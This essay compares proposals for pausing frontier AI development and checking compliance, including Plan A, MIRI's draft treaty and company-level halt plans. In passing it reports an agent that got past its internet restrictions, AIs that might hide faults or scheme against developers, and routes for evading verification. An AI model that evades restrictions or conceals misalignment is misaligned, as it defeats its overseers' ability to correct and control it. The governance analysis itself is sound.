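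The contained AIs would meanwhile do most of the research on alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could finish it in a decade, but believes a billion trustworthy AI researchers who think a hundred times faster than people might need only a few years. He expects to have to stop and reassess several times, because a misaligned AI could hide its faults until it was too late to correct them.

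Development therefore has to stop within a narrow range, where AIs are capable enough to help and weak enough to contain. At the default pace, these AIs would be only two months from superintelligence, according to the scenario as quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. If regulators measured capability badly, they could miss the range. Rodriguez and Cox report that the scenario's authors put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5–20%, and that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

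### Why Plan A doesn't stop for longer

AI Futures Project calls a full shutdown "Plan S" and is sympathetic to it, but expects it to collapse. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades and the Iran nuclear deal barely two years. It gives three other reasons not to wait too long. A secret project might succeed in somewhat more than a decade with only the small share of chips that inspectors missed. Better chips and methods would eventually let someone train a dangerous model in an ordinary university laboratory. And for as long as the shutdown lasted, people would face the risk of nuclear war or engineered pandemics without advanced AI's help.

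The length of a stop matters a great deal if treaties are fragile. An agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has a 60% chance of lasting ten years and a 36% chance of lasting twenty. If the yearly risk is 1%, those chances rise to 90% and 82%. The case for a 20-year ban is therefore much stronger if states can keep an AI treaty as reliably as their best weapons agreements.

A ban that collapses after 12 years has still given researchers 12 years, so the collapse alone isn't a decisive objection to a ban. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the scenario's counterargument that it would be better for the race to restart "sooner under good conditions, than later during a chaotic race". This assumes that conditions would get worse during a stop, but whether they would depends partly on how states used the time.

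Nate Soares of MIRI disagrees with Plan A for another reason. In remarks quoted in thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he predicts that people who work with AIs on alignment will probably converge on wrong answers and won't back off when they should. He still thinks trying Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to a shutdown.

AI Futures Project says the best versions of Plan S would stop improvements now and resume after several years of planning, which is also how Plan A begins. The two plans differ on whether building AIs as capable as top experts before alignment is solved helps or harms safety, and nobody can test that without building them.

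### Pacing within the United States

An international deal may not come in time. In its August 2026 post on pacing, AI Futures Project set out what the US government could require of American companies without a deal with China. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match its rules.

The simplest option is to stop training temporarily. The government could, for example, make companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. Companies would keep their revenue, and engineers could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply. AI Futures Project regards this as a stopgap until there are rules that let training resume.

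One such rule would divide each company's computing power. At least 70% would go to customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Since regulators would struggle to tell safety research from other research, they would require companies to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would therefore be funding work that its rivals could also use. The post assumes that safety research would still improve capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power would, so the effective share for capabilities would be about 10%.

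Alternatively, companies could do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei proposed a similar waiting period in November, but this one is three to four and a half times as long. If a company needed each generation of models to build the next, it could complete at most four generations in three years, compared with four a year under a 90-day wait. The rule would slow progress most when AI was improving fastest, and customers would often get a new model before the company's researchers could use it.

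AI Futures Project thinks a limit on risk would be best if the government could run it well. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work causes an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that risk below a maximum, such as 1% a month. A company could then move faster if it found a safer method. But assessors would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, under pressure from the companies, and a government could use their estimates to punish a company it disliked.

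The 1% monthly limit is also less strict than it sounds. In the post's example, assessors expect full-speed development from automated programming to AI better than top experts to take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of AI takeover, which regulation might reduce to about 40%. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total risk would be about 42% (1 − 0.99⁵⁴). If pacing stretched the same work to 30 months, the total would be about 60% (1 − 0.99⁹⁰). The monthly limit therefore has to fall as the work slows down, or slowing down could increase the total risk.

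All the authors would begin aggressive pacing roughly when AI can fully automate programming, which they define as the point where a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. Their median estimates of when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to begin sooner, though they all support trying moderate limits now. Domestic pacing could last about a year, the time they think China would need to catch up if American companies halted. If Chinese dominance became imminent, the United States would speed up again.

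### Advice for a company acting alone

*A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's essay ask governments to act. AI Futures Project mentions that companies could agree among themselves on a level of risk, or publish how they divide their computing power, but warns that if one company defected, they could all go back to racing. Other researchers have written for a developer that can't count on any agreement.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, published plans in October 2025 that depend on how much political will there is and how much time the leading developer has. In Plan A, a strong international agreement provides roughly ten years. In Plan B, the US government helps its companies keep a lead, which gives them one to three years for safety work. In Plan C, governments do little, but the leading company is willing to use up much of a lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, the company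 won't slow down noticeably, and perhaps 10 to 30 concerned employees do what they can with few resources.

Greenblatt co-wrote *AI 2040* with five others, according to *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, and the scenario uses the same plan letters a little differently. thezvi summarises its Plan B as sabotaging foreign projects to buy time, its Plan C as "Burn the Lead", and its Plan D as a race to superintelligence.

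Under Greenblatt's Plan C, if no government acts, the leading company should slow down when the danger is greatest and put its people and chips into safety. This is a unilateral pause, or close to one, limited by the company's lead. Anthropic's remaining promise to delay has a similar limit. Plan D is more useful to employees who doubt that their company would keep such a promise, because it concentrates on measures that need few resources, such as monitoring the AIs the company already uses.

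Joshua Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (January 2025) advises an imaginary responsible developer to keep increasing its models' capabilities until AI greatly speeds up research, rather than pause early, so that it stays influential. During this period, the company should spend most of its safety effort on preparation: warning others, securing its models against theft, and getting ready to use AIs for safety research. Later it could hand that research to AIs it has good reason to trust, help bring about a long coordinated pause, or sacrifice its own position if that would make the world safer. This plan has the same weakness as Anthropic's argument for staying at the frontier, because the company must give up its position after years of work to protect it.

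Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, asked the same month what the plan was if AI could replace top researchers by 2027. He proposed two minimum goals: nobody steals the models, and the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research isn't successfully scheming against its developers. To reach them, he wanted companies to keep models' reasoning readable, monitor models better, and study deception. These are all safeguards and research, so a company could do them without pausing. It might still have to stop if it reached that level of AI before meeting the goals.

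A government might also take over AGI development. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a state-run project continuously assess whether it is on track to control systems more intelligent than people, and stay able to move away from rapid development if the evidence suggests it is not.

### One model under each plan

Suppose a developer can't show that its new model is safe, and finds that the model can do most of the developer's research. The developer's nearest rival is five months behind.

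*A Narrow Path* would have required the company to stop before it reached this point. Its ban on AIs that improve AIs covers the model, so the company must stop using and developing it, and better test results next year would not lift the ban.

Under Aguirre's rules, the company can't continue with the model if it is autonomous and general as well as highly intelligent, or if it has used more computing power than the caps allow. If the model falls just short of those limits, the company must still give regulators safety guarantees that it can't provide. The company could try to turn the model into a tool, for example by limiting it to one branch of medicine and requiring a person to approve each step.

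Plan A's requirements depend on the date. Just after the two governments make their deal, the company stops training along with everyone else. In the early 2030s, it would already have published its training methods, and regulators at home and abroad would argue over whether the model was below the ceiling. If the company could show that the model couldn't escape or do serious harm from inside its data centre, it wouldn't have to prove that the model was aligned. Any version for the public would have to be bad at AI research.

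Under the American pacing rules, the model is close to the point where aggressive limits begin. During a temporary stop, it would keep serving customers, provided regulators judged this safe. If computing power were divided, the company could still use the model for research, but on a much smaller scale. If the model had finished training in the summer, the nine-month rule would bar it from research until the following year. Under a limit on risk, the company would have to withdraw the model or add safeguards until assessors accepted it.

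Without government involvement, Greenblatt's Plan C would have the company spend much of its five-month lead making the model safe, while his Plan D would leave concerned staff to monitor the model as best they could as research continued. Clymer would have the company use the security it had prepared, try to use the model for safety research, and warn others. Hobbhahn would first want to know whether the model was scheming and whether anyone could steal it. If the company still didn't know how to make the model safe after five months, none of these measures could stop the rival from catching up.

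### Benefits that people would miss

Stopping AI delays whatever good it would do. Astral Codex Ten calls preventing technological progress "historically one of the worst possible bets" and says it can cause poverty and mass death. But it argues that Plan A gives up less than it seems to, because AIs as capable as top experts would already cure diseases and produce enormous growth. People might have a cure for cancer by 2035 even though superintelligence was still years away. Rodriguez and Cox report that in the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% a year in 2032–33, after which nations limit growth to one doubling a year. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI froze at its present level, it would change the world over 20 years as much as the internet did.

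These replies assume that AI is about to become extremely powerful. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist quoted by thezvi, finds the whole scenario implausible because he doubts that superintelligence implies near-omnipotence. thezvi disagrees, but accepts that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A. thezvi also considers the scenario's economic forecasts too optimistic, but thinks the plan would still be viable if growth were much lower.

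The objection is stronger against *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre, because both would stop AI development well below the level of top experts. Aguirre replies that Tool AI could transform medicine and science without the dangers of AGI. He is probably right about many uses, since a system that designs drugs doesn't need to be able to run a company. But patients whose diseases only a more general system could have cured would be worse off under the ban, and nobody knows how many there would be.

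### A faster jump when the stop ends

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that a long stop could make its own collapse more dangerous. Plan A holds back software progress from about 2030 but lets companies keep building data centres. By his reading of the scenario, the world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033, and 100 times that by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion (runaway improvement of AI by AI) about five times faster.

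| If the deal collapses in | Extra computing power | Speed-up | A year's progress would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times (5²) | about two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 times (5⁴) | about 14 hours |

Governments would have no time to respond, and each would be tempted to race first in case the other did. Davidson admits that this matters little to someone who thinks an ordinary race would almost certainly end in disaster, but it matters far more to someone who thinks limited computing power would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion.

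Plan A proposes "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", in which each country would build its new data centres where its rival could easily destroy them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo said the aim was that, if the deal broke down, the world would return to roughly where it was before.

Forethought doubts that a country would carry out a threat to destroy a cheat's data centres. The fear of retaliation that preserves peace in a nuclear standoff would also keep China from attacking if America cheated, because America would respond by destroying China's data centres. In such an exchange, China would lose much of its economy, and might not slow America down if the Americans had already copied their best models elsewhere. To prevent a quick recovery, the two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots able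 to rebuild them.

Davidson would begin the other way round, by banning new data centres and letting capabilities rise slowly through better software. He concedes that new software is easier to steal than a data centre, and that larger models with readable reasoning may be safer than small ones that think in ways people can't follow. But governments could allow more chips later if software proved too risky, while they would find it very hard to destroy trillions of dollars' worth of chips they had already allowed. His order therefore seems better, at least until someone shows that the threat of destruction would work.

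*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports that Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's authors, supports building data centres only if growing quickly brings large benefits and both verification and the threat of destruction are reliable. A year of pacing within the United States would create much less of a problem, because fewer chips would accumulate.

### Advantage to authoritarian states

Amodei opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. AI Futures Project answers that the United States can slow down for about a year without losing its lead. It estimates that lead at four to eight months, but thinks a halt would also slow China, since Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and methods. American companies can't yet protect their models from state spies, so China might soon steal any capabilities the United States gained by racing. A country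 that slowed down and improved its security could end up further ahead.

This is a good argument for a short stop, but it doesn't support a long one. It also depends on a US government noticing in time that its lead is running out, and being willing to drop a safety rule when AI is most dangerous.

An agreement that includes China has the opposite problem, because it helps China catch up. Forethought says that under Plan A, America would have 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China 20%, and both would know the same published methods. If the deal collapsed and the two sides did destroy their new data centres, America's advantage in chips would return to about ten to one, but China would keep the methods. Davidson fears a Chinese victory could lead to a single global dictator, but he still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of AI takeover by much more than it raises this risk.

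China might also refuse. A critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, observes that China leads in batteries, robots and electricity generation, and may not believe that an eight-month gap in AI would ruin it. One of Plan A's authors replied that if China did catch up, America would have more reason to want a deal, because the side falling behind generally does. That reply works only if one side thinks it is losing, because neither has a strong reason to sign if both think they are winning.

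### Power over the stop

Whoever can stop AI development gains power over everyone who depends on AI. *Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for having no procedure for deciding what to forbid. In one episode of the scenario, Chinese and American regulators disagree about a new kind of training, and the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until they agree to ban it. The critique asks why a country would let its greatest rival destroy much of its economy without first agreeing on how to settle disputes. A leader could also make that threat for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

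One author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and thought even this loose arrangement would improve on the present. It may improve safety, but the reply doesn't address the complaint that countries would be reluctant to sign.

The critique also objects to surveillance. Plan A would give governments physical access to most of what people ask AIs to do, and its strongest privacy protection would cover only a small number of less capable systems. The author answered that the plan would still work with much more private use, and that surveillance would be worse if a few companies or one government controlled advanced AI. He conceded that only a full shutdown might be less worrying in this respect. Axios' *First look* (2026) also describes spreading power across more companies and countries as one of the plan's aims.

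A commenter went further, arguing that the governments carrying out any plan that avoids concentrating power could choose a nearly identical one that concentrates power in themselves. For example, they could keep Plan A's inspections but drop its privacy rules. This objection is serious because the public would need the governments' cooperation to find out whether they had done this.

Published training methods would help outsiders notice some abuses, though not officials' misuse of the data they collected. The bans in *A Narrow Path* would need less access to people's conversations, but somebody would still have to decide which systems to license.

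### The plans side by side

| Plan | What stops | When the stop begins | How long it lasts | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence, AIs that improve AIs, AIs that can escape or that nobody can bound | As soon as countries pass the laws | At least 20 years | A stable international system and a science of safe AI |
| Aguirre | Systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent; computing above the caps | As soon as governments act | No fixed term | Scientific understanding, capable institutions and a decision by humanity as a whole |
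| Plan A, first stop | All new training runs | Around 2029 | Until the early 2030s | Agreement on joint rules |
| Plan A, second stop | Gains beyond the level of top human experts | Mid-2030s | About five years, or indefinitely | Great confidence that AIs are aligned |
| AI Futures Project, US pacing | Some or all work on more capable models | At the latest when AI automates programming | About a year without China | Adequate safety, an international deal or imminent Chinese dominance |
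| Greenblatt's Plan C | Much of the leading company's capability work | When the danger is greatest | Part of a lead of two to nine months | The company has used up the lead it is willing to spend |
| Clymer's advice | Nothing at first; later perhaps a coordinated pause | After AI greatly speeds up research | No fixed term | Depends on the agreement |
| Hobbhahn's minimum goals | Nothing by default | Safeguards ready by about 2027 | Not applicable | Not applicable |

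## What must exist before a halt can be ordered and checked

If the American and Chinese presidents agreed tonight to stop all large training runs, their officials would first need to know where the AI chips are. Otherwise, a company could keep training in an unlisted data centre. Officials would also need to see what the large data centres were running, because from the outside, one serving customers looks much like one training a new model. And they would need the legal power to order the stop, or a company could go to court and keep training until the judge ruled.

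The order would have to define the forbidden work precisely enough for an engineer to know whether a planned experiment was legal. Inspectors whom both countries trusted would have to check that companies obeyed, and penalties would have to outweigh anything a company or state could gain by cheating. There would also have to be a procedure for restarting, or the halt might end whenever a government lost patience. A gap in one part can make the others useless. For example, knowing where all the world's chips are achieves little if no law forbids any use of them.

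### The Off Switch

MIRI wants governments to build these parts first, as an "Off Switch", and decide later whether to use them. MIRI argues that the work could take years, so governments that waited until everyone agreed on the danger might start too late. Officials could use the switch to stop only the training of new models or also the use of existing ones, for months or for decades.

MIRI expects advanced AI to escape human control by default, but *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also gives people who doubt this reasons to want governments to be able to monitor and restrict AI projects. A government with this ability could keep dangerous models from terrorists, limit the spread of dangerous capabilities, prevent unauthorised use, and slow changes that might upset relations between powerful states.

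These reasons support some parts of the switch better than others. Keeping a model from terrorists requires good security and control over releases, but not the power to stop training worldwide. MIRI also considers it uncontroversial that people should be able to halt AI if they choose to, but someone who thinks a halt would do great harm might reasonably not want one to be easy to order.

MIRI leaves the most political questions open, including who should control the switch, whether a US president could halt AI development tomorrow and under which laws, and how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing a real danger. It also asks how to stop an official from using the switch to seize power, or a misaligned AI from using it to shut down other AIs.

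### Computing thresholds in the draft agreement

MIRI's most detailed design is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty of fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations that chips perform. MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

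| Training | Rule under the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Company reports its code and data in advance, uses only approved methods, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |

The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

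An inspector can estimate the size of a run by multiplying four numbers:

> total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that the run actually achieves. For example, take 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips that run for 30 days at 40% utilisation. Each can perform 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 30 days contain 2,592,000 seconds:

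> 2,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.05 × 10²⁴

This is about twice the limit, so the run would be illegal. It would pass the monitoring threshold after three and a half hours and the limit after about 15 days. With less precise 8-bit numbers, the chips could work twice as fast and pass the limit in about a week.

The company could mislead the inspector by claiming 15% utilisation instead of 40%, which would lower the estimate to 7.7 × 10²³ and make the run look legal. Besides counting chips, inspectors therefore need to see records of the work or measure how much power the chips use.

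MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ training operations is very low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and Aguirre's proposed cap of 10²⁷ is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. MIRI chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods will get more from the same computing power.

### Tracking chips, their use and research

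Under the draft, owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to register these clusters. The cutoff fits the training limits, since 16 H100s using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation would need about a week to reach 10²² operations but two years to reach 10²⁴.

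Governments would begin with the largest sites, which contain most of the chips. Under MIRI's timetable, they would monitor every cluster above 10,000 H100s on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100. They would have two years to track down the rest, despite the 120-day deadline. Large sites are hard to hide because each H100 uses 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts before cooling. To find smaller sites, officials would rely more on sales records, interviews and whistleblowers.

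Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is feasible while so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and it needs a machine that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

Companies could still use their chips to run existing models. Inspectors would monitor the chips through cameras and measurements of power and network traffic, and could rerun some of the work companies declared to check that the results matched. They could also require slow connections between chips, because today's training methods need chips to exchange far more data than running a model does. Where inspectors couldn't rule out forbidden work, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

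Nuclear inspectors already do similar work. The International Atomic Energy Agency collects data from over 1,400 cameras and maintains more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. Devices inside AI chips might eventually let inspectors monitor the chips remotely, but MIRI accepts an estimate that developing versions that could resist secret tampering by a state would take two to five years.

The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, make it possible to spread training across unmonitored sites, or improve AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, could continue. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments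 to keep track of many of them.

### Pause orders, inspections and violations

If monitoring revealed worrying behaviour or capabilities, the treaty's technical body could pause one run or a class of runs until it considered them safe to continue. This is stricter than most companies' pause clauses because an outside body decides when to restart, but the draft includes no test for "safe".

A country that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days. It could also request an inspection of a suspicious site, and the other country would have to give access within 24 hours. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year.

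These inspections have a serious flaw. They need the unanimous approval of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. Each would also gather its own intelligence, and a veto would itself look suspicious, but it would be better to give each country a right to some inspections that the other couldn't veto.

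Each country would set penalties severe enough to deter individuals and companies from forbidden research. The Council could require a country to accept more monitoring or give up chips, and could call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could use cyberattacks or military force to stop a project aimed at superintelligence, including one in a country outside the treaty. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large clusters and could still face attack if it resumed dangerous work.

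Under the draft, members should not treat a justified attack as an act of aggression. Neither China nor the United States seems likely to accept this if the other bombs its data centres. The precedents MIRI cites include sabotage and air strikes against Iran and the bombing of Iraq, in which powerful states attacked much weaker ones. The threat of force might deter cheating between two nuclear powers, but using force could start a war.

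### Plan A's audited data centres

Plan A, the joint American and Chinese scheme in *AI 2040*, would allow companies to train new models during part of the 2030s. Auditors would therefore have to tell permitted from forbidden training, which is harder than detecting whether any large training run is happening.

Astral Codex Ten describes how the two governments would order the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers. The governments would trace existing chips through customer records and the electricity that large sites use. They would then move the chips to licensed data centres, called "whitesites", where each country's auditors could see what the other was running. The monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare, which is less than MIRI's estimate for tamper-resistant devices inside chips, perhaps because auditors could visit the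 sites and check the equipment for tampering.

AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. But MIRI points out that the danger depends on how many chips remain unmonitored, not just on their share of the total. If a country had the equivalent of 10 million H100s, the missing 1.5% would be equivalent to 150,000. Using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, those chips could together perform 10²⁷ operations in about 78 days.

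One such run would not necessarily lead to superintelligence, and AI Futures Project thinks a secret project would need more than a decade to reach it. It is much less sure of its modelling than the 98.5% figure suggests. In *Additional research for Plan A*, its researchers write that they had different intuitions about secret projects and still have "substantial uncertainty".

### What one company needs in order to stop

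A company that wants to stop its own work needs smaller versions of the same parts. It should start with an up-to-date inventory of every training run that records where the run is taking place, which base model it uses and who can stop it. The inventory should also list the models in internal use and the teams and AI agents that use them. Otherwise the company might stop the run that alarmed it but overlook an agent that another team had built on the same model.

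At all times, someone on duty must have the authority to stop a run without asking permission. If the company rents its data centres, its contracts should require the owners to act on that person's order. MIRI also asks whether there would be several independent ways to shut down a data centre, in case one failed.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends a risk-monitoring team, separate from the people managing the risks, to estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development. It also recommends detailed plans for events such as the discovery of an unacceptable risk or the theft of a model. Both proposals are for a state-run project, but a private company could adopt them.

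The company should also rehearse a halt, because people hesitate in an emergency. In September 2026, after acknowledging the alert, OpenAI's staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run whose agent had got past its internet restrictions. In a drill, a manager could tell the night shift that a model in training had reached the live internet. The staff would then find and pause every run that shared its base model, cut off its agents, and preserve the evidence, while an observer timed them. A false alarm need not set training back much, because a run can resume from its last saved state.

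None of this requires a treaty or new technology. A company can't keep a promise to pause until it can list its own training runs.

### Preparing before the crisis

Governments may have only weeks to arrange a halt. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, a September 2026 post, describes a hypothetical president who suddenly becomes alarmed about superintelligence and calls an emergency meeting. It compares this scenario with the Cuban Missile Crisis, which President Kennedy and about 15 advisers had 13 days to resolve. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, took three years to negotiate and two more to implement.

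The author expects a scramble of two to four weeks, followed by a rough interim deal that places strict requirements on large data centres and gives about three months to prepare a better deal. The author estimates that fewer than 100 people now work full-time on monitoring and verifying frontier AI, and that an interim deal could multiply that number by 100 or even 1,000. The author therefore thinks work on sophisticated hardware and cryptographic proofs can mostly wait until after the interim deal, and that people should first concentrate on what officials could use and trust immediately, such as satellite and thermal images, records of chip sales and rules for inspections.

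This is good advice about inspections. On MIRI's timetable, governments could find nearly all the large clusters within the three months of the interim deal if they had already begun tracking chips. But postponing work on hardware would be risky. If secure devices take two to five years to develop, even a thousand times as many people probably couldn't deliver them in three months, because chips take a long time to design and manufacture. Governments would have to extend the interim deal repeatedly and rely on inspectors in the meantime.

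AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* argues that delaying a deal would probably make it harder to verify, because the United States and China would have spent years producing chips as adversaries. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, finds that near-term research and policy changes could make future agreements cheaper to verify and ease states' security worries.

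### Ways around a halt

#### More efficient methods

Limits on computing power become weaker as training methods improve. MIRI cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and MIRI's limit would no longer prevent it. Regulators could lower the limit, but they would also have to monitor smaller clusters. After two years, the cutoff of 16 H100s would have to fall to fewer than two, and regulators might eventually have to monitor home computers.

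This is why MIRI would restrict research. If the restrictions reduced the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to 1.3, the same hundredfold gain would take between 17 and 18 years. But ideas are harder to track than chips, and MIRI accepts that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a new approach without anyone noticing. A single discovery can also suddenly cut the computing power needed. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

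AI models can now do some of this research themselves. MIRI wrote in 2025 that the models available that August did not obviously seem capable of bringing superintelligence much closer just by running. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research, so inspectors may soon have to check what existing models are working on. MIRI considers this much harder than detecting a new training run.

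#### Hidden sites

MIRI thinks intelligence agencies can probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, is unsure about sites with 1,000, and expects those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A hidden cluster of 1,000 could pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 12 days but would need 32 years to reach 10²⁷, so small sites are dangerous mainly if methods improve a great deal or many sites can work together. MIRI also estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so tracing those chips would be more urgent than finding every small cluster.

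#### RL training across many sites

Small sites can work together more easily on RL training than on pretraining. Much of the computing power in RL goes into having the model attempt tasks, which resembles ordinary use of the model. Many sites can run these attempts separately and exchange relatively little data, so slow connections between chips would be less of an obstacle.

MIRI's draft partly deals with this. It counts as one cluster any chips networked to work together, restricts research on distributed training, and caps further training of existing models at 10²³ operations. But someone could reach that cap in about 73 days with 16 H100s, which they would not have to declare.

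#### Models already released

Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. MIRI estimated that by mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and the weights of many are public. Its draft would let people keep using these models and forbid only large modifications. A halt could prevent more dangerous models but not remove the dangers of those already public, so it becomes less useful each time developers release a powerful model's weights before it begins.

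### Abuse of the power to stop

MIRI acknowledges that governments could abuse a system that concentrates AI chips in known places, monitors training and tracks researchers. It argues that the present course is worse, because superintelligence might give unrivalled power to between one and ten people. It suggests limiting officials' authority to narrow purposes, sharing control between countries and making the system transparent.

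This comparison is persuasive only to people who expect superintelligence. The Off Switch is also meant to appeal to people who don't, and they could reasonably see the surveillance as the greater danger. The draft treaty's safeguards are weak against its two most powerful members. The Executive Council would review every attack made in the treaty's name, but since it decides unanimously, the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. Until the Council admitted them, other countries would have to obey rules they had no vote on.

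### What exists at the end of 2026

| Part | What exists | What is still a design |
|---|---|---|
| Location of chips | Sales records, export controls, satellite images and a concentrated supply chain | A shared international register |
| View of what data centres run | Companies' own records, and METR's access at Anthropic | Monitoring that rival states would both trust |
| Legal power to order a stop | Existing national powers, whose reach MIRI lists as an open question | A clear power to halt training, and a treaty that extends it across borders |
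| Definition of forbidden work | A way to count operations, and proposed thresholds | Agreed thresholds and a list of banned research |
| Inspectors | Nuclear inspectorates as a model, and a few evaluators at AI companies | An international AI inspectorate |
| Penalties | Fines under California's SB 53 for breaking a company's own framework | Penalties for exceeding an international training limit |
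| Restart procedure | Companies' internal reviews | Approval by an independent body |

Governments could develop some of the tools for checking a halt without first agreeing to one. IFP, a US think tank, recommends building a fully verifiable data centre, funding verification research, and having intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor other countries' computing power without those countries' help.
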